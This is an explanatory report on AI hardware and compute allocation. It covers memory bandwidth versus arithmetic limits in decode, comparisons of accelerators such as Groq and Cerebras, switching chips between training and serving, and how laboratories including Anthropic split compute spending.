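In a training update, a chip processes thousands of tokens together. It reads each parameter from memory once and uses it for all the tokens, so its arithmetic rate limits its speed. Prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, works the same way because the whole prompt is available from the start. In decode, in which the model generates its output, it can't begin a token before finishing the previous one. For a single user, the chip has to read every active parameter again for each token, so memory bandwidth limits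 its speed.

Training takes much more memory per parameter than running a model does. A common training setup stores 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this comes to 1.1 terabytes, as much as 14 of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold, before counting intermediate results. Serving the same model takes 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. But a server also keeps a cache for each user, which grows with every token. The cache stores attention results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

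Links between chips are much slower than a chip's memory. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a catalogue by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 8 terabytes per second for the memory of Nvidia's B200 chip. For close relatives of the B200, it lists 0.9 terabytes per second between chips in the same 72-chip rack and 0.1 terabytes (800 gigabits) per second over the wider network.

During training, thousands of chips exchange large volumes of data, but a step can take seconds, so the chips can send results while they calculate. In decode, the messages are small but must arrive quickly. If eight chips share every layer of an 80-layer model, they exchange results about 160 times per token. At 200 tokens per second, that leaves at most 31 microseconds per exchange, even if everything else took no time.

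| | Training update | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rate | Usually the limit | Usually the limit | Mostly idle with few users |
| Memory bandwidth | Rarely the limit | Rarely the limit | Usually the limit |
| Memory capacity | About 16 bytes per parameter, plus intermediate results | Parameters and the prompt's cache | Parameters and a growing cache for each user |
| Links | Large volumes among thousands of chips | Moderate volumes within a group | Small messages with very little delay |

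### Operations per byte

Each second, an H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory. A computation can therefore keep the arithmetic units fully busy only if it does at least 295 operations for each byte it reads.

Decode for one user does far fewer operations per byte than that. Each parameter occupies 2 bytes and needs two operations per token, so the chip does one operation per byte and uses 1 ÷ 295, or 0.3%, of its arithmetic rate. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture-capital firm Wing, gives similar figures for AI chips in general, with decode doing one or two operations per byte on chips designed for two to three hundred.

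Operators can close the gap by batching, which means writing the next token for many users at once. With n users, the chip reads each parameter once and does n operations per byte. If parameters were all it had to read, 295 users would be enough to keep it busy. The 1% utilisation that Sardana and colleagues assumed for writing answers corresponds to about three users at a time. Prefill doesn't need batching, because the chip does 1,000 operations per byte when it processes a single prompt of 1,000 tokens.

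Lower precision hardly changes the number of users needed. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do 591 operations per byte, but each byte holds a whole parameter instead of half of one, so it still takes about 295 users. A B200 does 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 1,125 per byte, and each byte holds two parameters, so it takes 281 users. Wing reports that from Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin chips, low-precision compute rose at least 56-fold and memory bandwidth 11-fold. Storing parameters in fewer bits has offset much of that difference, but only for models that still work well at lower precision.

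Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because each token uses only some of the sub-networks. If each token goes through one sixteenth of them, an H100 must serve about 4,700 users at once for the average sub-network to have 295 tokens to process. Racks of many closely linked chips make such batches practical because the operator can spread the sub-networks across the rack and pool its users' requests.

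### Long contexts and fast replies

Batching helps with parameters because all users share them, but each user has a separate cache. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, each cached number occupies 2 bytes and is used in 16 operations per token, so the chip performs 8 operations per byte of cache it reads, however many users it serves. Each user's cache takes 0.33 gigabytes for a context of 1,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for 131,000.

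The next table applies this to a server with eight H100s. It assumes that memory always runs at full speed and that links cause no delay, so real servers would be slower.

| Users | Context per user (tokens) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Arithmetic rate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 191 | 191 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 179 | 5,400 | 10% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 112 | 34,000 | 60% |
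| 11 | 131,000 | 44 | 480 | 3% |

With long contexts, eleven users fill the server's memory. The server then produces about one seventieth as many tokens as it does for 300 users with short contexts, and almost all of its arithmetic units are idle.

Customers who want fast replies also force the operator to use smaller batches. At 150 tokens per second per user, the server can read 179 gigabytes per token, and the parameters take up 140 of those. The remaining 39 gigabytes are enough for 118 users with 1,000 tokens of context each, but not for a single user with 131,000. Tom's Hardware explains that a chip produces the most tokens when it serves many clients at once. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which documents the firm's public benchmark, accordingly lists speed per user and output per chip as separate measures.

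Software can raise the number of operations per byte without adding users. One method, multi-token prediction, drafts several tokens and has the model check them in a single pass, so one read of the parameters can produce more than one token. It works best when the next few tokens are easy to guess.

Long contexts are now typical of commercial use. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra say in *AgentX* (2026) that long sessions with coding agents and similar programs dominate the traffic companies serve. An agent repeatedly sends its whole history back to the model, and in their recorded sessions the cache covered more than 95% of the input. They argue that older tests, which use a single exchange of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, misrepresent this work. Their benchmark replays complete sessions, including the pauses between turns and the sub-agents that a main agent starts.

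### An index for agent workloads

Peak FLOP per second is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and interconnect. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. Support for low-precision numbers also affects the result.

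By this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do the work of eight H200s, although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller and it has only about twice as much memory (278 gigabytes against 141). Much of the difference comes from the links between chips, which let more of them share one copy of a model. If a model's parameters take 600 gigabytes, a server with eight H200s has 66 gigabytes per chip left for users' caches. A rack of 72 GB300s sharing one copy has 270 gigabytes per chip left, about four times as much. Higher bandwidth and lower precision presumably account for the rest of the eightfold advantage.

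In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to estimates of chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times for agent workloads, while their peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. If a laboratory owned a typical mix of chips and divided it between training and serving in the same way in both years, its capacity for serving agents would have grown considerably faster than its capacity for training updates.

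Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and GB300. In mid-2026, they supplied 73% of the capacity for agent workloads but only 50% of the compute. Per unit of compute, they provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as the other chips.

The published range for the growth, 4.2 to 5.1 times with 90% probability, reflects uncertainty about which chips the makers shipped. The choice of workload adds more uncertainty, because the index uses a very long context of 262,000 tokens. According to NVIDIA, a rival benchmark from Artificial Analysis uses recorded coding tasks whose requests average about 27,000 tokens. An index based on those tasks would give less weight to memory capacity. The index also leaves out differences in software. When Epoch AI checked it against the Kimi K3 model, GB300s delivered about half the predicted throughput.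 The growth estimate still holds if other chips fall short by the same proportion, but those with less mature software might well do worse.

Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew by a larger factor. Epoch also estimates that Nvidia's next chip, the Vera Rubin VR200, will have only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

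Nvidia claims a much larger improvement. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports company measurements in which Vera Rubin systems processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 systems on coding agents. NVIDIA (2026) also says that Vera Rubin led the agent tests in MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark. According to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, the gain per watt with Kimi K3 was more than tenfold at the same response speed, but the organisers had not yet confirmed this result.

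These figures measure output per unit of power, whereas Epoch AI's figure measures capacity per chip. The speed that users require probably affects the comparison too. In the earlier example, eight H100s could not serve even one long-context user at 150 tokens per second, so any system that could would have an infinite advantage at that speed. A claim of "up to" 30 times can therefore be accurate without describing the average customer's gain.

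### Eight accelerators compared

Chips with a different balance of arithmetic and memory can be much faster in decode, but they perform well over a narrower range of conditions. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight accelerators, running models directly on the hardware where possible and through online services otherwise. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, and Groq makes small chips for running language models. Both hold the model in SRAM, a very fast memory on the chip. The other accelerators keep it in DRAM, which is slower but stores far more.

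| Accelerator | Memory for the model (GB) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 16-bit operations per byte at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 |
| AMD MI300 | 192 | 5.3 | 247 |
| Google TPUv5e | 16 | 0.82 | 241 |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 64 | 2.0 | 319 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 | 21,000 | at most 6 |
| Groq | 0.23 | 80 | 2.4 |

The last column is the arithmetic rate divided by the bandwidth. For the H100 and MI300, it uses half the arithmetic rates that Golden and colleagues list, because those rates apply only to 8-bit numbers or to calculations that skip zeros.

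A Groq chip needs two or three users to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 295 for an H100. When running Llama 3.1 8B with few simultaneous requests, Cerebras took 23% as long per token as an H100, Groq took 30% and SambaNova took 49%.

The ranking changed with larger models and batches. Golden and colleagues estimated these cases with a performance model because their hardware could not run every combination. Holding Llama 3.1 70B took between 2 and 576 accelerators. Groq offered one of the best combinations of speed and energy use in decode when the calculation ignored communication between chips, but not when it included it. Cerebras did best with small batches. As batches grew, chips from SambaNova, AMD, Google and Nvidia offered better combinations, at a batch size that depended on the model and the context length.

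Specialised hardware also has to stay busy to be energy-efficient. Idle Nvidia and AMD chips drew 20% of their rated maximum power, while SambaNova's drew 40% and Cerebras's 80%. A Cerebras system matched the energy per token of a 32-chip H100 cluster only if it was working at least 34% of the time.

Software was the largest practical problem. PyTorch, the usual toolkit for building models, has more than 3,000 operations, but Groq and SambaNova supported only a few hundred. Preparing a model for Groq's chips could take over 4,500 seconds. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and only versions that Groq's engineers had prepared by hand would run. But these difficulties had little effect on the measured speeds, since six months of Groq software updates did not change them significantly. Golden and colleagues attribute the differences in speed mainly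 to the hardware.

The comparison leaves out Blackwell and Rubin chips and uses the first generation of Intel's Gaudi accelerator, so it is better evidence of how chip design affects performance than of which chip to buy now.

### Chips for part of the work

Several makers now combine two kinds of chip, one for prefill and one for decode. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* reports that Nvidia paid $20 billion for Groq's inference business in December 2025. Nvidia then announced the LPX rack, in which its GPUs (general-purpose AI chips) handle prefill and Groq chips handle decode. Groq's design trades nearly all memory capacity for bandwidth, so one large model needs hundreds of chips. Training a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter would take about 4,900 Groq chips for storage alone, though the GPUs in the same rack can still train models.

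AMD and Cerebras announced a similar combination in July 2026, with a rack of 72 AMD chips for prefill and Cerebras wafers for decode. The companies claim it produces five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras hardware alone. That comparison favours the combination, because Cerebras hardware drew as much power in decode as in prefill, according to Golden and colleagues. Most buyers would learn more from a comparison with AMD chips alone. Cerebras also has an arrangement with Amazon, whose Trainium chips do the prefill. Intel has demonstrated a system that uses Nvidia GPUs for prefill and SambaNova chips for decode.

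A wafer can also train models. Golden and colleagues note that Cerebras's open software is mainly for training and supports more than 30 kinds of workload. The constraint is the wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.1 terabytes, which would fill 25 wafers unless the system kept most of the data elsewhere.

Separating the phases means moving each user's cache from one kind of chip to the other. For Llama 3.1 70B with 131,000 tokens of context, moving the 43-gigabyte cache over a single 800-gigabit-per-second connection would take 0.4 seconds. The delay is usually tolerable, because operators can use several connections at once and an agent's next request adds only a little to the cache, but the network still adds to the cost.

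The start-up d-Matrix has tried to avoid the choice between small SRAM and slow DRAM. According to HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip*, its Raptor chip places up to four layers of DRAM directly under the arithmetic units, so data travels a few micrometres vertically instead of across the edge of the chip. The company claims about 20 times the bandwidth per unit of area of Nvidia's Rubin. It has not publicly demonstrated its performance figures. Each card holds 32 gigabytes, so a group of 72 cards holds 2.3 terabytes, compared with 20 terabytes in a rack of GB300s. HotHardware considers the chip unsuitable for training the largest models.

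A chip for serving need not have unusually high bandwidth. Golden and colleagues describe Google's TPUv5e as optimised for inference, yet its ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is close to the H100's. It has less memory and a lower arithmetic rate. Google has since designed separate TPUs for training and serving, but its recent TPU7x does both on a large scale. The TPU7x supplied about 14% of the agent capacity in Epoch AI's estimate, and Google used 8,192 of them for a single entry in the MLPerf Training benchmark, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. In the same round, Nvidia trained on 10,240 GB300s, the chip with the eightfold advantage over the H200 in serving agents.

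SemiAnalysis includes OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, in its inference benchmark. The chip's results prompted an article in the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, *Jalapeño 跑分炸场，GPU 推理路线开始分裂？*, on whether inference is beginning to split away from GPUs.

### Whether to specialise

The case for specialised chips is strongest in decode, where a general chip may use only a few percent of its arithmetic rate. AI Central describes arithmetic units sitting idle during decode and much of the memory system sitting idle during prefill. A company with enough customers to keep separate prefill and decode chips busy can stop paying for the idle parts.

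Training includes work on both sides of this divide. Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning is mostly decode, and it took 87% of the time in each round for Kimi K2. A chip that was excellent at training updates but poor at decode would slow such a round, and a decode chip could help with training even if it couldn't perform updates. The labels "training chip" and "inference chip" can therefore be misleading, because the physical difference is between decode and everything else.

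A specialised chip that does its job at a third of the cost of a general chip must be busy at least a third as much to break even. That can be hard even for a popular service, because the right mix of chips depends on what customers do. A planner using an older test with 8,000 input tokens per exchange would provide for 8,000 tokens of prefill. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history, 95% of them cached, needs only 5,000 tokens of prefill but takes up over twelve times as much memory during decode. A company that bought chips for the first workload and then served the second would have too much prefill hardware and too little memory.

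Changes in model design could move the limit back again. If a new form of attention made the cache of Llama 3.1 70B ten times smaller without changing the arithmetic per token, the server with eight H100s could hold 116 users with 131,000 tokens of context each, instead of 11. It would use about 30% of its arithmetic rate instead of 3%. Hardware built around the old cache would have more memory and bandwidth than it needed. Limited support for new operations adds to the risk, because a laboratory might have to wait for the chip's maker to support them before it could try the new design.

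General chips have also improved too quickly for a fixed comparison to be very useful. If Epoch AI's eightfold estimate is right, a decode chip that was five times as good as an H200 for serving agents would have been worse than a GB300 one generation later. This argument is somewhat weaker if the next generation serves agents only 2.2 times as well. ServerNews reports that Vera Rubin is up to twice as fast per chip as GB300 in MLPerf Training, so Nvidia's next generation may improve training and serving about equally.

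For now, general chips seem the safer choice for a laboratory that expects its models to change, with specialised decode chips for traffic that is large and steady. A laboratory that designs its own chips has more control because it can also fit its models to the hardware. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends that experienced users fit their models to the hardware, but warns that a model trained on one chip may not perform well on another without further work. A laboratory has more of this work to do if it has fitted its models closely to the first chip.

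## Whether the same machines can be switched between training and serving

General-purpose chips can both train models and serve customers, but this helps a laboratory only if it can move the chips from one job to the other. Capacity is fungible if the laboratory can move it easily, which depends largely on how much time the laboratory has.

A company can move a chip to a different job within hours, provided that the software and the links to other chips suit both jobs. Over weeks or months, it can rebuild a site, for example by adding network links so that machines that used to serve customers separately can train one model together. At its next purchase, it can buy a different mix of hardware. For example, a company with too many decode chips can order fewer next year, though it may have little other use for the ones it already has.

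### Serving by day and training by night

The Chinese company DeepSeek says, in an account reposted by Atlas Cloud, that it uses all its machines to serve customers at daytime peaks and returns some to research and training at night. During the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, Chinese time, serving its V3 and R1 models took 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each node holds eight Nvidia H800 chips, so serving took 2,224 chips at the peak and 1,814 on average.

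The difference comes to 9,840 chip-hours a day, or 18% of what the peak fleet could supply. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), so the freed chip-hours equal 4.8 hours a day on the whole training cluster. They may have been concentrated at night. If serving used all 278 nodes for 16 hours a day, the average implies that it used about 124 nodes for the other eight, which would free 1,230 chips each night.

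Loading the data for a new job can be quick. Resuming training of a 70-billion-parameter model requires 1.1 terabytes, which a single 800-gigabit-per-second connection can deliver in 11 seconds. The full switch takes longer because the operator also has to finish or move customers' requests and restart the software.

Anthropic has done something similar with Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that most of the chips served customers, while Anthropic used some for training in the evening and paused the training runs during the day, when more requests came in.

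A training run that gets the machines for eight hours a day takes three times as long as one that runs around the clock. A laboratory in a hurry to release its next model is unlikely to accept that for its main run. Night hours are better for work that can pause or finish by morning, such as small experiments and batches of rollouts. The spare capacity that a company keeps for sudden surges in demand also suits such work, because any job on those machines has to stop at short notice.

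Customers in other time zones leave fewer quiet hours. Anthropic says its agreement with Amazon includes more serving capacity in Asia and Europe for its growing international customer base. If a company can send requests to machines on another continent, requests from the European evening can use machines that are less busy in the American morning, and the total load varies less over the day. The company then needs fewer machines to meet peak demand, but it also has fewer idle machines to switch to training at night.

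### Networks and locations

Even if a chip can handle both training and serving, its network connections may not suit both. A large training run needs fast links among thousands of chips, whereas separate groups of serving chips hardly need to communicate. A training cluster can therefore serve customers, although much of its expensive network then sits unused. The operator of a serving site often has to improve the network before the machines there can join a large training run.

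Some designs make regrouping easier. According to Converge Digest, Amazon links 64 Trainium chips into a server with 6 terabytes of shared memory, enough for a large model and many users' caches. Google joins up to 9,216 of its TPU chips into one pod through software-controlled optical switches. The operator can do part of the work of rebuilding a site in software, by changing which groups of chips connect to each other without moving cables.

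Distance is harder to overcome. Albergotti, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Amazon's Trainium 2 machines for Anthropic are spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. If two sites trained one 70-billion-parameter model together in the ordinary way, each would have to send about 140 gigabytes of gradients at every step. This takes 1.4 seconds over an 800-gigabit connection but almost two minutes over a 10-gigabit one. A training step can take only seconds, so a serving site near its users, with ordinary long-distance connections, is a poor place for part of a large training run. It can still run smaller jobs that fit inside the site.

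### One pool of four chip families

Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The pool contains Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that decides which workload runs on which chip. Anthropic says the software took years of significant investment to build.

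The prospectus reports spending on serving separately, but omits most of what an outsider would need to judge how easily machines in the shared pool can be switched between uses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, what share of the pool each chip family provides, or how many gigawatts it has. A shared pool could mean that most machines switch uses every day, or that one team assigns them once a quarter.

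Anthropic says elsewhere that using several kinds of hardware lets it match workloads to the chips best suited to them. Moving a workload to other chips would therefore make it run less efficiently. A single job may also be unable to use the whole pool. For example, a training run that has to stay on one chip family can use at most a quarter of the machines in a pool divided equally among four families.

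Much of the work of moving between chip families is in software. Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment* attributes much of Nvidia's advantage to CUDA, software that Nvidia has improved since 2006 and that runs nearly any AI model on its GPUs. Software for newer chips has had less time to mature. When Amazon's chip designers lent Anthropic a first-generation Trainium for a weekend, an Anthropic employee found a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Anthropic had trained earlier versions of Claude on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and later agreed to train the next one on Trainium 2, so a laboratory can change chip families between models if it does the work required.

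A chip can also be able to run a model long before it runs it well. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that serving performance improved a hundredfold within 26 days of the release of DeepSeek's V4 model. On any one chip, a gain of that size must come from software, because the hardware doesn't change in 26 days. A laboratory that moved a new model on the first day to a chip family whose software wasn't ready could have found the extra machines almost useless.

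### Rollouts on separate machines

In reinforcement learning, serving machines can help with training without joining the training cluster. They generate rollouts while other machines update the parameters. The two groups can be far apart because they exchange little data. Each round of INTELLECT-2's training, for example, required 4,096 rollouts from volunteers' machines. If a rollout averages 10,000 tokens and each token takes 8 bytes, including its probability, the batch is about 0.3 gigabytes. The 32 billion updated parameters sent back to the volunteers' machines take 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes each.

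Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the rollouts would take under three seconds to send and the parameters about eight and a half minutes. The machines keep writing with old parameters until the new ones arrive, which makes the rollouts stale. If updates came every ten minutes and a batch took 20 minutes to write, finished rollouts would be about three updates old. In the INTELLECT-2 developers' test with a small model, rollouts up to four updates old did no harm. With an update every five minutes, the rollouts would be nearly six updates old, beyond the range of that test.

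INTELLECT-2 is evidence that the arrangement works, but not that it saves time or money. A rough calculation with the figures for Kimi K2, where rollouts took 87% of each round and updates 10%, suggests that the benefit would be a wider choice of machines rather than faster rounds. Suppose 100 identical machines write the rollouts together and then do the updates. If 90 of them wrote rollouts while the other ten did updates, and the work divided evenly, a round would take about as long as before. But those 90 machines would only have to be good at writing output, so the laboratory could use cheaper decode chips or borrow machines from the serving fleet. On workloads with shorter answers, where rollouts take about half of the time, this would apply to about half of the machines.

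Rollout machines must meet two conditions that matter less for serving. First, they must load new parameters often. Preparing a model for Groq's chips can take 75 minutes or more, so the chips would fall far behind if every update required it. Second, rollout machines must assign nearly the same probabilities to tokens as the training software does. A serving machine that saves memory with 4-bit numbers may match those probabilities less closely than one that uses the training formats. DeepSeek serves its models in formats consistent with training, which should make its machines easier to use for both rollouts and serving.

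### Hardware ordered a year ahead

Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It therefore has to guess that far ahead how many customers it will have. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Few planners would have ordered enough machines for that much growth, though revenue is only a rough guide to compute because prices and efficiency also change.

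The lead time makes a forecasting error much larger. Suppose a laboratory expects its need for serving machines to triple each year, but the need grows fivefold. If the laboratory orders 15 months ahead, it has 53% of the serving machines it needs when they arrive. If it could order three months ahead, it would have 88%.

If the laboratory had ordered equal numbers of interchangeable machines for training and serving, it could meet all the demand by moving machines from training to serving, but training would lose almost nine tenths of its planned capacity. The laboratory would have to turn customers away, cut back its research or buy more compute at short notice.

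Anthropic bought more compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. That was nearly as much as it had spent on all compute in the previous quarter. A laboratory with enough cash can get around the lead time for a while, but only if someone else has machines to spare. If demand rose at every AI company at once, higher prices would mainly determine who got the existing machines.

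The contracts also limit what a laboratory can change later. Tom's Hardware lists the terms of Anthropic's agreements, including these:

| Supplier | Hardware | Duration | Anthropic's right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | Google TPUs | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
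| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. The financing of the Broadcom leases also constrains it. Epoch AI explains that a company created for the deal borrows money to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt and the racks are the collateral, so Anthropic cannot swap them for another kind of chip in the third year just because its needs have changed.

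But these contracts fix only the kind of chip, so Anthropic can train on a leased TPU one day and serve customers on it the next. A five-year lease for a general chip therefore leaves much more room to change the split between training and serving than one for a decode chip. Buyers of Google's separate training and serving TPUs may have to decide part of that split when they order.

Contracted machines may also fail to arrive. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, Anthropic warns investors that partners might not find the money to buy chips, and that its cloud suppliers, which develop rival AI products, could put their own needs first. A laboratory that has ordered the right mix of machines could still end up with too few of one kind.

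### Whether specialised chips force a choice

If the best division of spending between training and serving stays the same as a laboratory's budget grows, the laboratory can order chips for each in that proportion and expand both, even if neither kind of chip can do the other's work. Using different chips therefore doesn't by itself force a laboratory to choose which use to expand, as a strong version of the hardware argument claims it does.

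The argument is more convincing when demand changes after the order. A laboratory might order 50 training machines and 50 decode machines, then find that it needs 80 to serve its customers. If only the decode machines can serve, it turns away 30 machines' worth of demand while training continues unaffected. With 100 interchangeable machines, it could serve everyone and leave 20 for training. Specialised hardware loses the laboratory customers, but it also protects research from pressure to serve them. With interchangeable machines, managers have to weigh new customers against training the next model every time demand rises.

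If customers need only 20 machines, 30 decode machines stand idle. Anthropic could face this problem, because it has to pay for its compute while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A laboratory could move general chips to any kind of training, but it would still have to pay for them without the lost revenue. Decode chips could write rollouts, produce data for distillation or run research agents, but they would be of little use for pre-training. By the Kimi K2 figures, about nine rollout machines keep one update machine busy, so just three or four training machines could use everything the 30 idle decode machines wrote.

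## How laboratories divide scarce compute, and how long both uses can grow

Even if managers at an AI laboratory can move machines freely between jobs, they have to decide which jobs come first. The laboratory needs compute to serve paying customers, who bring in revenue now, and free users, some of whom may pay later. It also needs compute for final training runs, which produce its models, and for the many smaller experiments that help researchers decide how to train them. Its staff use research agents, and its safety researchers test models and study how to control them, which also takes compute.

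Large technology companies have even more uses for their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements.

### What a machine in research costs

The opportunity cost of using a machine for one job is the value of the best other job it could do. Using a machine that would otherwise stand idle has almost no opportunity cost, which makes the evening a good time for Anthropic to train on Amazon's chips, as Albergotti reported it does. When customers want more than a laboratory can supply, each machine used for research costs the laboratory the revenue that machine could have earned by serving them.

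According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, so each dollar of serving costs brought in $6.84. Partner fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue, which leaves roughly $5.50. If the next dollar of serving compute earned as much as the average one, a rough estimate is that a dollar of compute kept in research would have to be worth at least $5.50 to Anthropic.

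The next dollar probably earns less than that. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that many customers pay for each token, but individual users can pay a fixed monthly price. Extra use by those subscribers brings in no immediate revenue, so a laboratory short of machines has a reason to limit subscribers before it limits customers who pay by the token.

The rental market also caps the opportunity cost of keeping a machine in research. If a laboratory can rent another machine at twice the usual price, that cost is at most the rent it would pay. The cap disappears when no machines are available to rent.

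### Final training runs and other research

Final training runs take a small part of the compute that laboratories use for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
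| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, the research totals come from their stock-market listings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models that each company released. They shifted the release dates by one quarter, because a company pays for a model's compute some months before releasing it. For each model, they calculated

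cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

They assumed Nvidia H800 chips, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to get a range for the total.

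Denain and Wu give a utilisation for reinforcement learning of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 10% and about 3%, so the same reinforcement learning would cost roughly three times as much under the appendix's range. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of a model's FLOP, the whole model would cost about 44% more. If the published estimate that final runs made up 12% of Z.ai's spending used the main text's range, the appendix's range would raise that share to about 18%, still a minority.

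The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on the training cost of its video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though this is too low because the research total still includes the work on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware it owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

These are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If a final run took 10% of the spending but achieved twice the utilisation of other research, it would account for 18% of the FLOP.

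Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Final training runs compete for compute with experiments at least as much as with customers. If a laboratory spends nine dollars on other research for every dollar on final training, it can make its next run several times larger by cutting experiments, without taking any machines away from customers. It would then lose some of the improvements in method that make later runs more efficient.

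### Anthropic's accounts

The public prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for a stock-market listing became the largest source of figures on how a frontier laboratory divides its spending. The next table separates Anthropic's filed amounts from the estimates that Tom's Hardware added.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times | Filed |
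| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times | Filed |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times | Filed |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times | Estimate |

The cost of serving customers comes to at most 44% of all compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. These are upper limits, presumably because the figure used for that cost, the cost of revenue, includes some expenses other than compute. Adding the estimate for free users raises the 2026 share to about 34%.

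Anthropic more than doubled its spending on serving, but serving's share fell because total spending almost quadrupled. That growth meant the company did not have to cut one use to expand the other.

Anthropic used a low share of its compute to serve customers, even though it says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Tom's Hardware infers that a shortage of machines, as well as greater efficiency, held down the cost of serving. If so, Anthropic kept about two thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use while it had customers it could not fully serve. Evidently, either it considered that work worth more than the revenue it gave up, or its contracts and hardware made it difficult to switch compute to serving quickly.

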